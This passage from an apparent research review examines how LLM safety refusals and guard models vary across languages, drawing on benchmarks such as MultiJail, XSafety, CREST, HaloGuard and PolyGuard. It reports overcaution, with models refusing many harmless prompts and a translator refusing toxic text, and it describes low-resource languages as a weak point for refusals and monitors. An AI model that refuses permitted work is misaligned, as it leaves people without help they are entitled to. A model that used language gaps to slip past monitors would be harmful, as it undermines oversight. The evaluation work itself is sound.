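*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, which has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the English prompts and an average of 15.9% in the other languages. The rates only partly followed resource level. Bengali again had the highest rate, but Japanese had a higher rate (21.0%) than Hindi (18.3%), even though Japanese has far more text on the web.

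An answer that doesn't refuse the request can still be harmless. In Hmong and Guarani, GPT-4 neither refused nor gave any real help in about two-thirds of its answers. Sometimes it only translated the request into English, and in some answers in low-resource languages it mistook a computer script for a theatre script.

The teams also handled translation differently. Yong and colleagues used Google Translate and did not investigate whether mistranslation caused the unclear answers. Wang, Tu and colleagues had professionals correct Google's output in two rounds, which changed 15.5% and then 3.4% of it. Deng and colleagues hired native speakers to translate MultiJail, and had others check a sample with a target pass rate of over 97%. When they switched to machine translation, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose only from 10.19% to 11.15%. This suggests that translation quality had little effect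 on average, but errors could still have made some prompts harder and others easier.

### Giving each cause its own term

The rate of unsafe answers in a language can reflect several causes at once. The model may answer unsafely in every language or only in that one, the request may be difficult, or the translation may have changed the request's meaning. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes by applying a statistical model to a much larger set of answers.

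The researchers ran MultiJail on 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They tested each model at two to four randomness settings, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each of the ten languages, for a total of 1.9 million answers across all configurations. GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 1 (full instructions for causing harm) to 5 (a clear refusal), and the researchers counted grades of 4 and 5 as safe.

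Their statistical model comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Here the students are the model configurations, the questions are the prompts, and a right answer is a safe one:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 0.5. The other terms are:

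| Term | Varies by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | configuration | General tendency to answer safely |
| δ | configuration and language | How much safer or less safe the configuration is in this language |
| β | prompt | Difficulty of answering the prompt safely in English |
| γ | language | Extra difficulty shared by all prompts in this language |
| τ | prompt and language | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
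| α | prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

As an illustration, take a fairly safe configuration (θ = 0.9, δ = 0), an easy prompt (β = −1, α = 1) and a slightly harder language (γ = 0.2). If the prompt has no special problem in this language, τ is 0 and

P(safe) = σ(0.9 − (−1 + 0.2 + 0)) = σ(1.7) ≈ 0.85.

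If the prompt is much harder in this language than in English, so that τ is 1.5, then

P(safe) = σ(0.9 − (−1 + 0.2 + 1.5)) = σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55.

The model and the language are the same in both cases, so neither one caused the extra unsafe answers. The average α in the study was 2.72, not 1. With that value, the same change in τ would lower the probability from 0.99 to 0.63.

The answers alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 0.5 to γ and subtracting 0.5 from τ for every prompt in a language leaves all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed about equally hard in every language and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that τ is small for most other prompts.

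The researchers tested this method on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had a gap. In simulations resembling the real data, between 2.5% and 27% of the chosen anchors had a gap. The method failed when half the prompts were harder in other languages and none were easier: 60% of the anchors then had a gap, more than if the researchers had picked them at random. The split between a language's general effect and its effect on particular prompts therefore depends partly on the method's assumptions.

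### Models that were least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Claude's five. Grok's answers were unsafe 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

Configurations of the same model behave alike, so counting models is more informative than counting configurations. With one configuration per model, 6 of the 16 models were least safe in English. If language made no difference, we would expect English to be the least safe of the ten languages for only one or two models. But four of the six are versions of Grok, so the evidence comes mainly from a single developer.

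The result doesn't depend on using English as the reference language. When the researchers refitted the statistical model with each of the other nine languages as the reference, 19 to 22 configurations were still least safe in English.

They also repeated the experiment on about 3,000 XSafety prompts, with one answer per prompt and 53 configurations. Again 22 configurations were least safe in English, but these included eight fewer from Grok and eight more from GPT. Which models are least safe in English evidently depends on the prompts as well as the developer.

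MultiJail's prompts were originally in English, so they might work better in English than in translation. The XSafety result helps to rule out this explanation, because most of XSafety's English prompts are themselves translations. Zhang, Patel and colleagues describe them as English-authored, but Wang, Tu and colleagues took 13 of the 14 categories from a Chinese dataset.

A joint test by government AI institutes also found that the gap depends on the type of harm. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report on Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Answers in other languages were generally slightly less acceptable than in English. On privacy, though, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below it for the other. (Comparing English with the best of several languages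 exaggerates its weakness.)

The older pattern is still strong in some small open-weight models, which Zhang, Patel and colleagues did not test. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four of them on 100 prompts in both English and Somali. They refused between 83% and 100% of the prompts in English but only 5% to 60% in Somali. Llama 3.1 8B refused every English prompt but only seven of the Somali ones. Safety can therefore be much weaker in a low-resource language, though not in every model.

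### Refusing without understanding

Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali only because it failed to understand the requests. To test this, Zhang, Patel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini check Grok's answers for signs of incomprehension, such as asking for a translation or replying off topic. It found them in about 4% of the Javanese answers and less than 2% of the Swahili, Bengali and English ones. Excluding these answers changed the unsafe rates by less than a percentage point, and the rate in English remained at least 6 points higher than in the other three languages.

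This check rules out obvious confusion but not partial understanding. GPT-4.1 mini had instructions to count any refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so a model that noticed one alarming word and refused would pass. Models do sometimes refuse without good reason. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless Punjabi prompts.

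Poor writing could also make a model look safe. An answer that offers only general information nobody could act on gets a 4 on the grading scale, which counts as safe. A model that tried to help in Javanese but wrote too vaguely might get that grade. The researchers read 300 pairs of answers from the configurations that were least safe in English. They found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages, so vagueness is probably not the main cause of the safe grades.

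Harmless prompts in every language would be a better check, because a model that understands the requests should answer them. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) includes both harmful and harmless prompts in 11 languages. Outside English, Llama 3.1 8B refused too few harmful requests, while Qwen2.5 7B refused too many harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would have missed Qwen's overcaution and made it look like the better model.

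### Gaps for particular prompts

Zhang, Patel and colleagues measured the share of non-anchor prompts that were harder to answer safely in each language than in English, even after allowing for the language's general effect. The share was 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Bengali was in the lower group even though MultiJail classes it as low-resource, so resource level doesn't fully explain the pattern.

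Answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali also varied more from one attempt to the next. If a model answers a prompt unsafely 30% of the time, a test with one attempt has a 70% chance of recording it as safe, while a test with ten attempts has only a 3% chance of missing the problem. The 2023 studies' main tests took one answer per prompt at the least random setting, so they could not detect this instability.

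The researchers also checked whether prompts that gained more tokens in translation had larger gaps. The correlation was almost zero (0.011), which is mild evidence that token length doesn't explain why particular prompts fail, but they used OpenAI's tokenizer for all the models. The test would also miss any harm that high fertility does to a whole language, because that would mostly appear in γ or δ rather than τ.

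### What bad translations explain

Zhang, Patel and colleagues scored the translations with four automatic quality measures. Better translations had slightly smaller gaps, with a rank correlation of about −0.10. Squaring this gives 0.01, so they estimate that translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in τ.

They also had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate all 945 translations in those languages from 1 to 5. The raters found 40 translations poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably flawed, or 11% in total. That is high for a dataset whose makers aimed for a pass rate of over 97%, though the two checks may have used different standards.

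The rank correlation between these ratings and the gaps was only −0.01, but the average τ was 0.58 for badly translated prompts and 0.13 for well-translated ones. Both results are possible because a few extreme cases barely affect a rank correlation. Six of the 50 largest gaps in the rated languages came from poorly translated prompts, compared with about two expected by chance.

In the most extreme of these, the Bengali translation turned a request to "hot-wire" a car into a question about warming one. The gap was 8.2, and only 43% of the answers were safe. It is not obvious why the answers became less safe when the request had lost its harmful meaning. The models may have guessed the real meaning from the rest of the sentence, which mentions the car's alarm, and helped anyway, or GPT-5.2 may have marked harmless answers as unsafe. Mistranslation can also hide a weakness, if a model gives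 a safe answer only because the request has become harmless.

The hot-wiring prompt, which contains an English idiom that is hard to translate, also distorts a broader finding. Zhang, Patel and colleagues report that large gaps cluster in physical crimes, and that theft has the highest average τ among the 100 largest gaps (4.0 over 18 cases). At least eight of those 18 cases are translations of the hot-wiring prompt, and they account for most of the apparent problem with theft. Without them, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, roughly the same as for discrimination (2.2).

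The 1% estimate may be too low for Javanese and Swahili, where gaps were most common, because no native speakers rated those translations. The automatic measures covered both languages, but they are poor substitutes for native speakers. Their average correlation with native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali and 0.09 in Chinese.

Newer datasets rely on similar checks. Al Sahili and colleagues had a language model translate seven English test sets. In the two sets that needed repairs, 978 of the 6,820 translations initially failed basic checks, and repeated attempts fixed all but four. In a trial run, some candidate translators had refused to translate harmful requests. Silently dropping such items would remove some of the most harmful ones and make the test easier. Across the collection, 1.2% of the checked items were still in English although they had passed the format checks. Another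 model rated 99.6% of the translations it assessed as preserving the original meaning, but Al Sahili and colleagues don't regard this as proof because no bilingual speakers confirmed it.

Checking a small random sample by hand can miss rare, severe translation errors. For *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), human reviewers checked 100 machine-translated prompts and approved about 97%. If severe errors were as rare as the six in 945 that Zhang, Patel and colleagues identified, a sample of 100 would have a 53% chance of containing none. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found those six more efficiently, by having native speakers read the prompts with the largest gaps.

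### Cultural mismatch

A perfect translation can still change how a request comes across. Native speakers looked at 30 prompts with large gaps and perfect translations, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One prompt asks for a person's Social Security number, an American identifier that may mean little to a Bengali speaker. In five of the 12, the request seemed less threatening or less specific in the other language, or its tone had changed. But the paper doesn't report how often such mismatches occur in prompts with small gaps, so they may be just as common there.

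The law can differ too. Canadian reviewers in the joint government test found that some copyright prompts no longer made sense for Cantonese speakers in Canada. One concerned the poems of T. S. Eliot, whose copyright expired there in 2016. Helping someone copy *The Waste Land* is legal in Canada, but a test that kept the original label would count the answer as unsafe. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. Adaptation makes a test more realistic but its versions harder to compare, so differences in content may again look like effects of language.

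Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tried to separate language from culture by writing two versions of each harmful prompt in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. One was a literal translation corrected by native speakers, and the other used local expressions and settings. They then examined the internal activations of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, without having the models write answers. They calculated the average difference between activations on harmful and safe English prompts, and measured how much of that difference appeared in the other four languages.

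In most cases, less than 10% of the difference seen in English remained in other languages, and sometimes the difference was reversed. Replacing the literal prompts with the local versions changed this share by at most about 3 percentage points in the three models with published figures. In these tests, the change of language mattered far more than the cultural setting. The main exception to the small remaining share was Llama in Swahili, which kept about 27% of the English difference with both versions.

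These results are weaker evidence about behaviour, because a model could represent harm differently in Hausa and still refuse harmful requests. The comparison also lacks a well-resourced language such as French, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from having little training text.

### Predicting results in a new language

If the terms of the statistical model describe something real, they should predict the safety of answers that weren't used to fit it. Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested this by leaving out one language at a time, fitting the model to the rest, and predicting which answers in the missing language would be safe. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe answer gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

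The average AUC was 0.875, so a developer can learn a lot about the tenth language from results in the other nine. Including τ made no difference, because a developer can't know which prompts will be unusually hard in a language without testing it. When the researchers instead left out a random fifth of the answers across all languages, τ raised the AUC from 0.887 to 0.939.

The comparison with simpler methods is weaker than it looks. Three of them could do no better than chance because they rely on past results in the missing language. A method using only each configuration's overall unsafe rate scored 0.701. The researchers did not try the obvious alternative of using each prompt's average safety in the other nine languages, which might have scored close to 0.875.

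### From refusals to monitoring

These results all concern models that answer requests, not monitors that read traces. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that answering safely and moderating both depend on recognising harm in the language of the input, but a model can recognise harm and help anyway. Grok presumably understands English at least as well as Bengali, so its higher unsafe rate in English more likely reflects what xAI trained it to refuse. A monitor built on Grok might still detect harm best in English, and the 22 configurations don't show how many monitors would do worse in English.

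Neither the figures for Javanese and Swahili nor the 1% estimate for translation quality applies to monitors. A MultiJail prompt is usually a single sentence, so one wrong word can change its meaning. A trace may repeat a harmful plan several times, which makes any one error less serious, but it also contains more sentences to mistranslate. The native speakers found that about 4% of the MultiJail translations were poor. If the same share of a trace's sentences had a serious error, a trace of 50 sentences would have an 87% chance of containing at least one. Reviewers would need to check the sentences that make the trace harmful or harmless, instead of giving the whole translation a single score.

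Repeated sampling does carry over, but what to repeat depends on the monitor. A guard model that compares a fixed score with a threshold gives the same trace the same label every time, so the tester needs several traces for each task. An LLM judge may change its verdict on the same trace, so the tester should also run it more than once on each trace. People should also check the verdicts in each language. In the joint government test, the judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, most often because it accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. A trace that raises a concern and then plans the harmful act could mislead a judge in the same way.

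The method for separating the prompt's effect from the language's would also work for monitors. Researchers could give many monitors the same traces in several languages and replace "safe" in the equation with "correctly classified". They would have to fit the equation separately to harmful and harmless traces. If a language made harmful traces harder to classify and harmless ones easier, the monitors would probably be too lenient in that language, as many judges are. If it made both harder, the monitors would be worse at telling the two apart. Because γ is a single number for each language, researchers couldn't tell from it which linguistic property was responsible.

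## Guards trained on some languages and tested on others

If developers change only the languages in a guard's training data and a performance gap between languages closes, a lack of data was at least part of the cause. Scores for each language can't identify the cause on their own. Experiments with multilingual guards suggest that a guard needs few or no safety examples in a language its base model already learned from general text, though false alarms remain common in a few languages. Most of these tests use prompts, and guards generally do worse on reasoning traces.

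### How CREST chooses its training languages

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, present a guard that covers 100 languages after safety training in only 13. It builds on XLM-R, an encoder that had already learned from ordinary text in all 100. They made the guard in four steps:

1. They translated the MultiJail prompts into every language, ran them through XLM-R, and averaged the resulting vectors to get one vector per language.
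2. K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, sorted the languages into eight clusters.
3. They picked one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster: English, German, Spanish, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino.
4. They translated Aegis 2.0, an English dataset with about 30,000 labelled training examples, into the other 12 languages and trained XLM-R to label the text safe or unsafe.

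The idea is that if XLM-R represents two languages similarly, what the guard learns about harm in one should carry over to the other.

### Scores in languages without safety training

The safety training for the larger version of CREST included German and Spanish but not French, Italian or Portuguese, and its average F1 was about 86 in both groups. In 11 low-resource languages that were also left out of the training, its F1 ranged from 82.6 to 86.3, compared with 86.3 in English.

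These averages understate the effect of false alarms because four of the six test sets contain only harmful prompts. A guard that flagged everything would score 100 on those four. The table separates those sets from the two that also contain harmless prompts.

| Language | Script | Harmful prompts only | Harmful and harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 88.7 | 81.7 |
| Galician | Latin | 88.7 | 80.8 |
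| Slovenian | Latin | 89.8 | 79.4 |
| Georgian | Georgian | 88.4 | 78.4 |
| Marathi | Devanagari | 89.5 | 78.0 |
| Pashto | Arabic | 86.9 | 77.1 |
| Icelandic | Latin | 85.9 | 76.2 |
| Hausa | Latin | 88.4 | 74.9 |
| Thai | Thai | 90.0 | 74.2 |

CREST scored higher in Thai than in English on the harmful prompts, but 7 points lower on the mixed sets, so it probably flags too many harmless Thai prompts. On one mixed set, where half the prompts are harmful, its F1 was 78.1 in English and 68.6 in Thai, close to the 66.7 it would get by flagging everything. Similarly, *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that language models' internal representations of harm get worse as a language's resource level falls, but this shows only when the harmless examples are difficult.

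CREST did worse on the mixed sets in Hausa and Icelandic, which use Latin script, than in Georgian, Marathi and Pashto, which don't, although Bansal and Mishra write that scores were more stable for languages in Latin script. Bansal and Mishra attribute the Icelandic result to complex word forms that the tokenizer breaks into many pieces, but did not test this. Georgian also has complex word forms, and CREST did better in Georgian than in Icelandic.

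The tests can't show the effects of truncation either, because CREST reads at most 512 tokens and the researchers removed longer examples from both the training and test data. They removed more examples in languages that the tokenizer splits into more tokens.

### Changing only the training language

Bansal and Mishra tested causes more directly by training separate guards on Hindi, Kannada or Sindhi alone and testing each on 15 South Asian languages. The average F1 was 85.6 after training on Hindi, 84.8 on Kannada and 78.0 on Sindhi. Hindi and Kannada worked almost equally well as training languages, even though they have different scripts and come from unrelated language families. Sindhi has much less web text than Hindi, so XLM-R probably learned it less well, and the Sindhi training examples may also have been poorer translations.

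The guard scored about as well on Assamese and Sindhi after training on Hindi safety examples as it did after training on examples in the language itself. On Assamese, it scored 83.9 after Hindi training and 84.7 after Assamese training. On Sindhi, it scored 86.1 after Hindi training and 85.6 after Sindhi training.

By contrast, training the Bengali classifier described earlier on Bengali script did little to help it with Bengali in Latin letters. Both results make sense if safety training carries over only between forms of text that the base model already represents in similar ways. *MrGuard* (2025) adds some support, since its guard's performance fell less than that of other guards in languages not covered by its safety training, including French, Hindi and Japanese.

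CREST's success says little about languages that the base model has never learned. Yoruba, for example, is not among XLM-R's 100 languages.

### What the clusters reflect

Some of CREST's clusters resemble language families, but others don't. One combines Russian with Finnish, Hungarian, Uzbek and Uyghur, while Turkish, a relative of Uzbek and Uyghur, is in another cluster with Arabic and Georgian. Basque, which has no known relatives, shares a cluster with Spanish and French. Malay and Indonesian, whose speakers can understand each other, are in different clusters, and Indonesian is in the same cluster as the invented language Esperanto.

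The clusters therefore describe how XLM-R represents the translated prompts, which depends on shared vocabulary, region and training text as well as how closely the languages are related. The researchers also used one translation system for the Indian languages and others for the rest, so some texts may look alike because the same system translated them.

Training a guard on a language from the same cluster as the test languages helped, but often not by much. On six South Asian languages, a guard trained on Hindi scored 86.3 and one trained on Chinese scored 82.7. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained guard scored 85.8 and the Hindi-trained guard scored 85.1.

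Bansal and Mishra report that training on both languages worked best in both clusters, with scores above 87. But on the two test sets that include harmless prompts, the combined guard did worst in both clusters. Adding the second language seems mainly to have made the guard flag more often. Bansal and Mishra also didn't compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen at random or by resource level, so it is unclear whether the clustering itself improved the guard.

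### HaloGuard's false alarms in Hindi and Thai

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a prompt guard built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and trained on synthetic examples in 46 languages. In an early design, the developers translated only the harmful examples, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The script triggered this error only because of the imbalance in the training data. The developers then added harmless examples in every language.

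They tested the finished guard on PolyGuardPrompts, a set of translated prompts in 17 languages. The table gives error rates, in percent, for the guard's 0.8-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions.

| Language | False positives, 0.8B | False negatives, 0.8B | False positives, 4B | False negatives, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| Ten other European languages | 16.2 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
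| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| Arabic | 22.9 | 2.0 | 17.8 | 2.6 |
| Thai | 62.7 | 8.7 | 52.6 | 12.0 |
| Hindi | 68.5 | 5.8 | 60.7 | 9.3 |

The developers label the last two rows "Southeast Asian" and "Indic", but the test set has only one language from each group. They also compare the smaller guard's false positive rates with an English rate of 4.3%, which comes from different tests. On the same test set, the rates for Arabic and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean are almost equal to the English rate. The repair therefore seems to have worked for those scripts, although the developers don't publish matching figures for the early design.

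Hindi and Thai remain far worse. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this to the small share of harmful examples in the training data for their language groups, 28.7% and 30.1%. But the shares were even smaller for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) and for the European languages (26.7%). A shortage of harmful examples should make a guard miss harm, but the main problem here is false alarms. The total amount of safety data doesn't explain the gap well either, because South Asian and European languages each made up about 1.3% of the training set on average, though Hindi's own share may differ.

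Word order and morphology don't explain the pattern either, since Hindi puts the verb last and uses many endings, while Thai puts the verb before the object and has almost none. Resource level fits best, because both languages have less web text than the others in the test. But it doesn't explain such an abrupt jump well, since Thai has more than half as many web documents as Arabic in one large collection. Fertility could also explain the pattern, and the developers could check this by comparing false alarms with token counts.

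The larger guard raised fewer false alarms in both languages but missed more harm. Setting a separate threshold for each language would also trade false alarms against missed harm. The developers also trained HaloGuard on seven African languages, including Yoruba and Amharic, but publish no error rates for them, so Hindi and Thai are the worst only among the languages with published rates.

### How translated data can flatter a guard

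*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a guard's score can depend on the match between training and test data. The guard was trained on 1.47 million examples translated from an English safety dataset and 0.43 million real conversations, covering 17 languages in total. Other versions were trained on each part alone. The results below are for the version based on Qwen2.5, with F1 in the first two score columns and recall in the last.

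| Training data | PolyGuardPrompts | Other multilingual tests | Tests of unsafe text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated examples | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Real conversations | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |

Training on translations gave a 20-point advantage on PolyGuardPrompts and none on the other tests. PolyGuardPrompts comes from the same English dataset as the translated training examples, so the two share topics, labelling rules and the style of translated text. A developer who looked only at the PolyGuardPrompts result would greatly overestimate the benefit of the translated data.

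CREST's tests have a similar weakness, since Bansal and Mishra used machine translation for both the training data and the tests outside English. Machine translation tends to replace slang, misspellings and unusual phrasing with standard wording. A guard trained and tested only on translated text could fail on the original wording without this affecting its score.

Guards can perform differently on text that people wrote themselves. PolyGuard's training included Thai, but its Qwen2.5 version caught only 46% of toxic Thai tweets. Aegis-Defensive, an older guard built for English, caught 67%, though its false alarm rate is unknown. Insulting tweets also differ from the harmful requests that PolyGuard mainly learned to detect. Still, PolyGuard's misses and HaloGuard's false alarms suggest that Thai is difficult for both guards but leads to different kinds of errors.

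Poor translation doesn't obviously explain the results for Hindi. When Kumar and colleagues had people rate 50 of PolyGuard's translations in each language, Hindi had the highest average score, 84.7 out of 100, compared with 78.9 for Thai and 76.4 for Japanese, the lowest. Cleaner translations also don't reliably produce a better guard. Removing low-quality translations from the training data made the Qwen2.5-based guard worse on most tests and the Ministral-based guard better.

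### Translating before monitoring

A developer could translate everything into English before monitoring it, instead of training the monitor in more languages. This avoids the monitor's weakness in other languages but makes it depend on the translator.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta and two universities, compares translating toxic text before classifying it with classifying the original, across 17 languages. It scores classifiers by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and English-capable classifier scored higher than the best classifier that read the original and had not trained on similar data.

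Four of those wins, in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, are weak evidence because both approaches scored below 0.5. Both also scored below 0.5 in Hindi, and all five languages come from one dataset, so its labels may be reversed or otherwise faulty. Translation won in nine of the other 11 languages, often by a wide margin, such as 0.85 to 0.64 in Ukrainian and 0.96 to 0.75 in Turkish. The comparison somewhat favours translation, because the researchers chose the best combination after seeing the results and had more combinations to choose from for translation.

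Translation had a much smaller advantage over classifiers trained on similar text in the original language. It did better in only three of seven languages, and in Russian it scored 0.90 against 0.97. This again suggests that much of the gap comes from missing training data, though some of what is missing may be examples of the type of text rather than of the language.

With the classifiers held fixed, translation also helped more for languages with more web text and better translations, so the languages that most needed help benefited less. The results were more encouraging for LLM judges. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged toxicity more accurately after translation in six of seven low-resource languages.

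Translation can also introduce errors. The Llama model sometimes refused to translate toxic text, which would keep a monitor from seeing the passages it most needs to check. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language but improved detection in only 11 of 17. While building their training data, HaloGuard's developers found that translators turned terse or slangy requests into polished prose. One translator produced repetitive loops in more than a quarter of its Yoruba output. Even a small omission could matter in a reasoning trace, such as translating the Turkish *onaylamış* ("reportedly approved") as "approved".

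No one seems to have compared monitors on original and translated reasoning traces. The nearest comparison for safety guards comes from CREST, whose larger version scored 81.8 on South Asian prompts from IndicSafe and 84.9 on their English versions. Zhao and colleagues translated traces, but to see whether a model could answer questions from them. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) lists translation as an untested remedy for guards that check an AI agent's actions.

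A proper comparison would test one monitor on the same harmful and harmless traces in the original language, in a machine translation into English and in a careful human translation into English. The gap in performance between the original and the human translation would show how much worse the monitor performs because it is weak in that language, and the gap between the two translations would show how much of the improvement is lost when a machine does the translating.

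The test should also record the delay from translation, which *Translate, then Detect* doesn't measure. A guard model may need to write only one word, but a translator must write the whole trace. At 100 tokens per second, translating a 3,000-token trace would take 30 seconds. Translating each sentence as the reasoning model writes it would avoid most of that delay, but the translator would then lack the later sentences that might clarify an ambiguous one.
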